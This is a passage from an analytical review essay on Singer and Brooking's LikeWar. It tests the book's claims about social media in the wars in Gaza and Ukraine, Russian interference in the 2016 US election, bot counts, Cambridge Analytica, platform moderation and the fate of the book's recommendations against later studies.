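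Zeitzoff found that shifts in public support made the conflict less intense, particularly on the Israeli side. These shifts had a larger effect than the United States, Egypt or the United Nations did. This is the strongest evidence in the book that online attention can change what an army does.

Zeitzoff's estimate is still easy to overread. It describes the hours after a sudden change, so "more than halved" does not mean that Twitter users prevented half of the campaign. Singer and Brooking also say in chapter 1 that likes and retweets influenced which targets Israel chose, whereas Zeitzoff's main finding concerns intensity. They infer that Israeli commanders were watching their Twitter feeds, but the pictures that moved Twitter users were also on television and may have prompted foreign leaders to phone Jerusalem. Private calls do not appear in tweets or liveblogs, which could make governments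 look less important than they were. The study also covers only one conflict, which lasted about a week.

The next Gaza war, in 2014, fits the book's theory less well. By Singer and Brooking's figures, people used the hashtag #GazaUnderAttack more than 4 million times in a month, about twenty times as often as the one the IDF promoted. Yet Israel fought for seven weeks and killed more than a thousand civilians, compared with 105 in 2012. Many Israelis did think their government had given in to foreign pressure, and nine out of ten believed the army had missed its objectives. Online sympathy may have shortened the war, but it didn't stop it from being much bloodier than the one in 2012.

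Social media can also have an effect by changing how older media cover a conflict. In *Reading Twitter in the Newsroom*, Hatte, Madinier and Zhuravskaya (2021) used internet outages in Israel and the Palestinian territories as a natural experiment, since outages stop people from posting but have causes unrelated to the news. They found that witnesses' posts made American television reports on the conflict longer and more focused on civilian suffering. Twitter may therefore affect even politicians who never use it.

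### The Gaza war from 2023

Hamas filmed its attack of 7 October 2023 and published the footage. Brooking examined the aftermath with Layla Mashkoor and Jacqueline Malaret in *Distortion by Design* (2023), a report for the Atlantic Council's DFRLab. They described how Hamas released material on Telegram, which moderated very little, and other users reposted it on the larger platforms. On X, paid verification gave prominence to accounts that posted quickly and checked little. They studied how these design choices shaped outsiders' understanding of the war, but did not estimate any effect on the fighting.

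If such footage was meant to break Israel's will, it failed, since the attack united Israelis behind a far larger war than those of 2012 and 2014. Israel then lost much sympathy abroad. Gallup found that American approval of its military action in Gaza fell from 50 percent in November 2023 to 32 percent in July 2025. Israel tried to fight back online, partly in secret. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had spent about $2 million on a campaign that used fake accounts to lobby American lawmakers.

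Israel kept fighting for two years, apart from two truces, until the United States, Egypt, Qatar and Turkey brokered a ceasefire in October 2025. By then Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 67,000 Palestinian deaths. Governments seem to have mattered more than the online public in this war, the reverse of what Zeitzoff found for 2012, though public anger may have influenced those governments. A likely reason is that Israel had limited aims in 2012 and could stop early without giving up much, whereas after 7 October most Israelis thought their security depended on defeating Hamas.

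There is little research to settle the matter. Studies of the Israel-Palestine conflict on social media are mostly descriptive and cover single episodes, according to *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel-Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026).

### Ukraine in 2014 and from 2022

Singer and Brooking treat Russia's 2014 campaign in Ukraine as a triumph of online deception. After protesters drove out Ukraine's pro-Russian president, Russian media spread stories of atrocities against ethnic Russians. Some were based on real events, such as a fire in Odessa that killed at least 31 people, most of them pro-Russian protesters. Others were invented, including a report that Ukrainian soldiers had crucified a three-year-old boy. Philip Breedlove, then NATO's supreme commander in Europe, called the campaign "the most amazing information blitzkrieg" in history. They also quote the journalist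 David Patrikarakos, who thought winning the war of words mattered more than having the most powerful weapons.

However, Russia also relied heavily on soldiers. It already had a large naval base in Crimea, and its commandos seized the peninsula when Ukraine, according to its acting defence minister, had only about 6,000 infantry ready for combat. In eastern Ukraine, the government was defeating the separatists in the summer of 2014 until regular Russian troops crossed the border in August. The propaganda probably helped recruit separatists and confuse foreign governments, but it could not hold the territory by itself.

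Russian television also seems to have worked best on people who already agreed with it. Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas compared Ukrainian districts that could receive it with those that could not. They found that it won votes for pro-Russian parties in 2014 mainly where voters already leaned towards Russia. Among people who leaned the other way, it had little effect or backfired.

When Russia launched its full invasion in February 2022, Ukraine was much better at winning attention. Within three weeks, Singer published a Politico article called *How Ukraine Won the #LikeWar*. He credited American officials with "pre-bunking", or exposing false stories before the other side can use them, and President Volodymyr Zelensky with presenting himself as an ordinary, brave man who had stayed in Kyiv. Some of the most popular stories were untrue. Ukraine's air force later admitted that the "Ghost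 of Kyiv", a fighter pilot who had supposedly shot down six Russian planes, was a legend.

Singer was right about the contest for Western sympathy, but that contest did not decide the war. At the end of 2025 Russia still held about a fifth of Ukraine. Sympathy mattered most when it led governments to send weapons. For months in late 2023 and early 2024, the US Congress held up a large aid package and Ukrainian gunners had to ration shells, even though polls still showed that most Americans viewed Ukraine favourably.

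The war in Ukraine also tested the claim that anyone can now reach an enemy's people. In March 2022 Russia blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. Ukraine's messages reached Berlin and Washington much more easily than they reached Russian voters, whose will Ukraine should have attacked according to Clausewitz's theory. Most Russians still told pollsters that they supported the army, though they may not have answered honestly because Russia jails critics of the war.

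### Gangs and cartels

The book's most direct link between a post and a killing comes from Chicago. Shaquon Thomas, a 20-year-old rapper and gang member, survived two shootings and then mocked the gunmen's aim in a YouTube video that drew over 2 million views. His rivals killed him a week later. Four days after that, a teenager shot another young man who had insulted Thomas online. Here the post itself provokes the violence, because a gang that ignores a public insult loses status.

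Singer and Brooking extend the point to Mexico's drug cartels in three sentences of chapter 1, which mention execution videos set to music and Instagram pictures of gold-plated rifles. Their argument would be much the same without this example.

Later researchers have paid more attention to recruitment. Rafael Prieto-Curiel and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2023 that the cartels had to recruit at least 350 people a week to replace members lost to killings and arrests. In 2025 researchers at El Colegio de México and Northeastern University identified about 100 TikTok accounts with apparent links to organised crime, many of which offered work or advertised the cartel life. That year Mexican officials said that a cartel had used false job offers on social media to lure young men to a training camp in Jalisco. Social media evidently helps cartels find recruits, but this research doesn't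 show that it decides which cartel controls a city.

### The dispute over the word "war"

Military reviewers accepted that social media affects conflict but mostly rejected the book's larger claim. In *Social Media as War?* (2018), Kori Schake, then deputy head of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, argued that the book is less about warfare than about social media's effects on society, and that it falls far short of proving that the technology has changed the nature of war. Singer and Brooking write that Clausewitz would have understood "almost everything" the internet is doing to conflict. Schake replied that, if so, the nature of war has not changed.

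Brett Swaney of the National Defense University reached a similar conclusion in Joint Force Quarterly in 2019. Soldiers often distinguish the nature of war, which is always violent and political, from its character, which changes with weapons and methods. Swaney agreed that social media was reshaping the character of war and called it a seismic shift for strategy, but he was not convinced that war's nature had changed. Steve Leonard, a former army strategist who reviewed the book for the Modern War Institute at West Point, said that the question of whether warfare had undergone a revolution remained unanswered "at least for now".

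These reviewers were less sceptical about the book's examples. Swaney repeated as fact the book's claim that a wave of social media broke Mosul's defenders before Islamic State arrived, and Leonard called its stories about the group compelling. Schake admired the comparison of the hashtag to an artillery bombardment and listed Twitter's effect on Israeli strikes among the book's interesting facts.

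Singer and Brooking have a good answer to Schake's use of Clausewitz. In chapter 1 they say it "would have stumped even Clausewitz" that a few private companies set the rules of the battlefield and can change them during a fight. A general in 1832 did not need a foreign company's permission to address the enemy's population. This is new, and the blocking and removal of accounts during the wars in Gaza and Ukraine made it more important. But it shows only that the conditions of war have changed, since a telephone company can also affect a war without phone calls becoming combat.

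They could also reply that "war" is partly a metaphor, as the title *LikeWar* suggests, but they do not always treat it as one. In chapter 1, Singer and Brooking write that online struggles began to look like war and that "soon enough, they would become war". When an army uses posts to frighten a garrison before attacking it, the posts are part of a war in the ordinary sense, but an election campaign that uses the same techniques is not war, because nobody is using force.

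Calling online conflict "war" has practical consequences. Publishers Weekly called the book an "overwrought jeremiad". It objected that the book's military language supports calls for companies to police dangerous speech, and said that readers who value free speech might dislike the "conflation of words with warfare".

An example from chapter 7 makes the objection more serious. Janna Jihad, a Palestinian girl, was seven when she began using her mother's phone to film protests and confrontations with Israeli soldiers. She told reporters, "My camera is my gun." Singer and Brooking call her "a child soldier in a new kind of war". Under the laws of war, an enemy may shoot at soldiers. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its 2009 guidance on civilians in combat, does not count political propaganda as taking a direct part in hostilities, so a civilian with a camera keeps her protection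 from attack.

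## Russian interference, the 2016 US election and the proposed remedies

Singer and Brooking apply the same idea of war to the 2016 US presidential election. They write in chapter 5 that the race "stands unrivaled in the extent of algorithmic manipulation", and in chapter 9 that Russia's online operation "very much altered world history". Investigators have since confirmed that the operation took place and who ran it, but there is much less evidence that it changed the result.

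### The Internet Research Agency's campaign

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg that paid young Russians to post under false identities. Singer and Brooking describe one of them, a philosophy student who earned about $1,500 a month. Colleagues who wrote for foreign audiences on Facebook earned twice that. According to documents leaked in 2014, workers' daily quotas included fifty comments on news articles and posts from six Facebook accounts.

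Some sockpuppets posed as organisations. @Ten_GOP claimed to speak for Tennessee's Republicans and had 136,000 followers, ten times as many as the state party's real account. Others posed as news services or ordinary people. "Jenn Abrams", supposedly a sassy American teenager, had nearly 70,000 followers, and dozens of news outlets quoted her, including the BBC and the New York Times. The agency also targeted the left. Its "Blacktivist" account urged people to vote for Jill Stein, the Green candidate.

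Official investigations support most of this account. Special counsel Robert Mueller charged the Internet Research Agency and its financier, Yevgeny Prigozhin, in February 2018. His 2019 report concluded that Russia had interfered "in sweeping and systematic fashion", but did not establish that Trump's campaign had conspired with Russia. It quotes instructions from February 2016 for the agency's staff to criticise Hillary Clinton and support Trump and Bernie Sanders.

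The Republican-led Senate Intelligence Committee agreed in 2019 that the agency had tried to help Trump. It found that the agency had targeted African Americans more than any other group. It also found that the agency became more active after election day, which suggests that dividing Americans was a goal in its own right. After years of denials, Prigozhin said in November 2022 that he had interfered in US elections and would do so again.

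### Reach and persuasion

According to Singer and Brooking, the agency's bots produced 2.2 million election-related tweets in the last three months of the campaign. They add that Twitter delivered Russian propaganda to users 454.7 million times, and that 126 million Facebook users saw Russian disinformation. They think the Twitter figures are probably too low.

Those figures are far too high for the agency itself. They appear to be Twitter's totals for a much broader group of about 50,000 automated accounts with any sign of a link to Russia, even a single login from a Russian internet address. In January 2018 Twitter reported that the agency had run 3,814 accounts, which posted about 176,000 tweets in the two and a half months to mid-November 2016. Only 8.4 percent of those tweets, or roughly 15,000, were about the election.

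Facebook's figure was an estimate of how many people might have had one of the agency's posts in their feeds over about two years, including months after the election. The company told the Senate that such posts made up about one in 23,000 items in users' feeds. The book also says that users shared Blacktivist's posts 103.8 million times. This seems inconsistent with the data Facebook later gave the Senate, which show about 30 million shares for all the agency's pages combined.

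Even accurate figures of this kind measure only how often posts were delivered to users. Posts can change an election result only if enough people in the deciding states notice them, believe them, and vote differently or stay at home because of them. Someone who already planned to vote for Trump could read a hundred pro-Trump posts without changing their vote.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, tracked individual voters. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April and October 2016, and the polling company YouGov asked the same people after the election how they had voted. They also collected the posts from every account each person followed and searched them for material from accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian.

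They estimate that 32 million American users had at least one such post in their feeds. But 1 percent of the people in the study, about fifteen people, accounted for 70 percent of the exposure. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

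Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed their choice of candidate or their views on eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border. They found no meaningful relationship. Their central estimate was that the posts reduced support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a plausible range from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

Even the top of that range, a gain of 0.78 points among Twitter users, would not have changed the result unless the effect was much larger in Wisconsin than elsewhere. Twitter users were about a fifth of American adults, so the gain across the whole electorate would come to about 0.16 points. If all those voters switched from Clinton to Trump, the gap between the candidates would change by about 0.3 points. Clinton needed to win Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and she lost Wisconsin by 0.77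 points.

The study was not an experiment, and a handful of heavily exposed people strongly influenced its estimates. It also covers only Twitter, while the agency did much of its work to reach black Americans on Facebook and Instagram. A campaign to keep black Democrats from voting would hardly show up in a sample where the most exposed people were committed Republicans.

Christopher Bail and colleagues reached a similar result in 2020. They surveyed 1,239 Twitter users twice in late 2017, about a month apart, and found no substantial change in six measures of political attitudes and behaviour among those who had interacted with the agency's accounts. But the surveys took place a year after the election, when Twitter had already removed many of the accounts.

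Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. Doubts about the 2016 result may have made people more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020. If so, books that credited the agency with changing history contributed to that effect.

### The stolen emails

Russia's other operation depended much less on social media. In spring 2016, officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, broke into the Democratic Party's computers and the email account of John Podesta, the chairman of Clinton's campaign. WikiLeaks published party emails in July, just before the Democratic convention, and began releasing Podesta's on 7 October. Mueller charged twelve GRU officers in 2018.

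Singer and Brooking discuss the leaked emails mainly as material for bots to spread, and say that botnets produced between 48 and 73 percent of the retweets when the emails first came out. But journalists also covered the emails for weeks, and the first release led the head of the Democratic National Committee to resign. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a communications scholar, argued in *Cyberwar* (2018) that the leaks probably helped elect Trump by shaping news coverage and the questions in the televised debates.

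This is a more plausible way to reach undecided voters than the agency's tweets, since people who never used Twitter would hear about the emails on the evening news. Nobody has managed to measure the effect, partly because FBI director James Comey announced eleven days before the vote that agents were examining newly found emails connected to Clinton, and she lost support around the same time.

### The bot counts

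Singer and Brooking write that roughly 400,000 bots on Twitter tried to sway the election, two-thirds of them for Trump. The number comes from a 2016 study by Alessandro Bessi and Emilio Ferrara. They ran an early version of the bot-detection program Botometer on the 50,000 most active accounts in the election conversation, found about 7,200 likely bots, and applied a similar proportion to all 2.8 million accounts. This may overstate the total, because the busiest accounts are probably the most likely to be bots, or to look like them.

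The program also makes mistakes. It scores each account on features such as how often the account posts, and the researcher decides what score counts as a bot. Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser showed in 2020 that Botometer mislabelled many humans as bots and many bots as humans. Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil found that, at a common threshold, it had flagged nearly half the members of Congress on Twitter. Even a detector that wrongly flags only one human in twenty would count 140,000 out of 2.8 million humans as bots.

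The 400,000 is therefore a rough guess. Twitter's list of the agency's accounts is more reliable because the company could see login and registration data that outsiders can't, though it never published its method in detail. Singer was also imprecise about Mexico's 2018 election, telling Knowledge at Wharton that bots generated a third of the online conversation. The book's figure is just over a quarter of posts, including those by human trolls.

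The book also claims that fake accounts changed how real conservatives talked. Jonathon Morgan and Kris Schaffer compared the language of conservative Twitter accounts, Trump's Facebook page and the comments on Breitbart, a right-wing news site. In April 2016 all three suddenly began to share phrases, and anti-Semitic language increased. Singer and Brooking conclude that sockpuppets and bots introduced this language and that humans copied it. But Trump was also closing in on the Republican nomination that month, which gave his supporters the same events to talk about.

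### Trump's campaign and Cambridge Analytica

Chapter 6's discussion of 2016 is mostly about Trump's own campaign. He seemed authentic because his tweets were unpredictable and clearly his own, while as many as eleven staff members sometimes worked on Clinton's. He also produced several stories a day, which journalists felt they had to cover. Singer and Brooking value his free media coverage at $5 billion, nearly twice Clinton's. His supporters on Reddit supplied jokes and attacks that the campaign could adopt, or disown if they were too offensive.

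The Trump campaign's advertising is the book's best example of inundation. A team of about 100 people under Brad Parscale, a former web designer, ran almost 6 million versions of its online ads. They varied the wording, picture or colour, saw who clicked, and used the results to choose what to show similar people. Facebook's software could find these people even in rural areas where television advertising would have cost too much.

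Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook executive, agreed that digital advertising had won Trump the election. In a memo that leaked in 2020, he dismissed Russia and Cambridge Analytica as explanations and called Trump's digital advertising campaign the best he had ever seen. Bosworth had run Facebook's advertising business, so he was judging the power of his own product.

Experiments have found much smaller effects. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck combined 59 experiments on political ads, most of them from the 2016 campaign, and estimated that an ad moved vote choice by 0.7 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Minali Aggarwal and colleagues tested an $8.9 million online campaign against Trump on 2 million people in 2020. The campaign did not change average turnout, but turnout rose by about 0.4 points among likely Biden voters and fell by about 0.3 among likely Trump voters.

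Testing many versions of an ad has better support. Luke Hewitt and colleagues examined hundreds of ads that campaigns had tested in 2018 and 2020, and found that some worked much better than others. A campaign that finds its best ads can therefore persuade noticeably more people for the same money. But Parscale's team mostly measured clicks, which may not show which ads win the most votes.

Thomas Fujiwara, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz compared counties where Twitter had caught on early with similar ones where it had not. They found that Twitter slightly lowered Trump's share of the vote in 2016 and 2020. His tweets could still have helped him through television, but this comparison wouldn't show that because television reached every county.

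Cambridge Analytica was a British political consultancy that had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most without their consent. Singer and Brooking say it reportedly gave the campaign 5,000 data points on 220 million Americans, and they quote a whistle-blower who said it targeted people's "inner demons". After a three-year investigation, the UK Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, concluded in 2020 that the firm had mostly used standard methods and widely available software, and that it may have exaggerated its claims about its data. She also found no significant involvement in the Brexit referendum, whereas the book says the firm had worked for the Leave side.

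The data was misused, and Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion to settle US privacy charges. But detailed voter profiles may do little to make messages more persuasive. In a 2023 study, Ben Tappin and colleagues found that messages chosen by a single characteristic of the voter were as persuasive as those chosen by several.

### The power of the platforms

Chapter 8 argues that a few companies set the rules for these contests, mostly without wanting to. Section 230, a 1996 US law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post and for good-faith efforts to remove it. The companies could therefore write their own rules, and usually did so after a scandal. In August 2017, Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, which shields websites from attack, cut off a neo-Nazi site. He told his staff he had woken up "in a bad mood" and said that nobody should have that power.

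Commercial interests also shaped the rules. According to Singer and Brooking, Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged that Trump's call to bar Muslims from the country was hate speech under Facebook's policies, but left it up because removing it would have driven away conservative users.

Later events support the chapter's argument. In January 2021, Twitter and Facebook suspended President Trump after his supporters stormed the Capitol. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, restored Trump's account within a month, and later spent more than $250 million to help elect him.

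In 2018 Singer told Knowledge at Wharton that companies intervene when customers are angry and the companies fear regulation, and he expected this pressure to make them clean up their platforms. The same pressure can also lead them to moderate less. On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, Meta announced that it would end fact-checking in the United States.

### The recommendations and their fate

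In chapter 9, Singer and Brooking ask governments to treat online manipulation as a security threat, companies to accept political responsibility, and users to check what they share. They cite as models the Baltic and Nordic countries, which combine public education with warnings about foreign campaigns, and a Cold War group of US officials who exposed Soviet forgeries. Much of this advice was adopted, but American institutions later abandoned a good deal of it.

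| Recommendation | What followed | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| A coordinated US response to foreign influence | The State Department and FBI expanded their work, and an intelligence centre opened in 2022 | Congress let the State Department's centre lapse in December 2024. The Trump administration disbanded the FBI task force in February 2025 and announced the end of the intelligence centre that August |
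| Disclosure of who pays for online political ads | Facebook and Google opened public ad libraries in 2018 | Congress did not pass the Honest Ads Act, which would have made disclosure compulsory |
| Release of evidence about foreign campaigns | Twitter published the agency's tweets in October 2018 | X ended free data access in 2023, and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle in 2024 |
| Company action against falsehoods | Facebook expanded its payments to outside fact-checkers | Meta replaced them in the United States with notes written by users |
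| Study of possible harms before launching new features | The European Union has required large platforms to assess such risks since 2023 | The law remains in force, and the EU fined X €120 million in December 2025 for other breaches of it |

The loss of data makes the book's claims harder to test. Eady and colleagues relied on the list of accounts that Twitter released, and an outside researcher would struggle to repeat their study on X today.

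The advice to users has more experimental support. It comes from a Stanford study in which professional fact-checkers judged websites better than historians and students did, because they quickly left a page to read about it on other sites. The Stanford team calls this lateral reading. In a later trial with 499 Nebraska high school students, those who took six lessons in it improved more than those who had their usual classes.

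Kevin Aslett and colleagues reported in 2024 that people who searched online to evaluate false news stories became more likely to believe them, particularly when the search returned poor sources. Singer and Brooking tell readers to seek a second opinion, then a third and a fourth, but the quality of those opinions seems to matter more than the number.

### The free-speech objection

Officials who closed the government offices said they were ending censorship. Two Republican-led states had sued the Biden administration for pressing platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections, and in 2023 a federal judge largely agreed with them. The Supreme Court threw out the resulting order in 2024 because the plaintiffs had not shown that the government caused their injuries, so it did not rule on when persuasion becomes coercion.

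The objectors' best example comes from October 2020, weeks before the presidential election, when Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story based on files from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Twitter feared a repeat of 2016 and suspected that the files had been hacked, and many former intelligence officials thought the story looked like a Russian operation. But the laptop was genuine and the reporting was accurate, and Jack Dorsey, Twitter's chief executive, soon admitted that blocking the links had been wrong.

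Singer and Brooking give similar examples themselves. A Facebook rule against praising violent resistance to occupation led to mass deletions in Palestine and Kashmir, and the company removed posts in which Rohingya Muslims documented atrocities by Myanmar's army. They respond that the companies already decide what billions of people see, so pretending to be neutral only hides that choice. They also say that the right to hold a hateful opinion does not include a right to be celebrated for it.

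This is a reasonable defence of much of their programme. An office that exposes sockpuppets run from St Petersburg doesn't silence any American. The objection is stronger against their proposal to treat people who "consciously" spread foreign disinformation as "aiding and abetting enemies". Somebody would have to decide what those people knew, and the laptop story shows how easily officials and companies can get that wrong.
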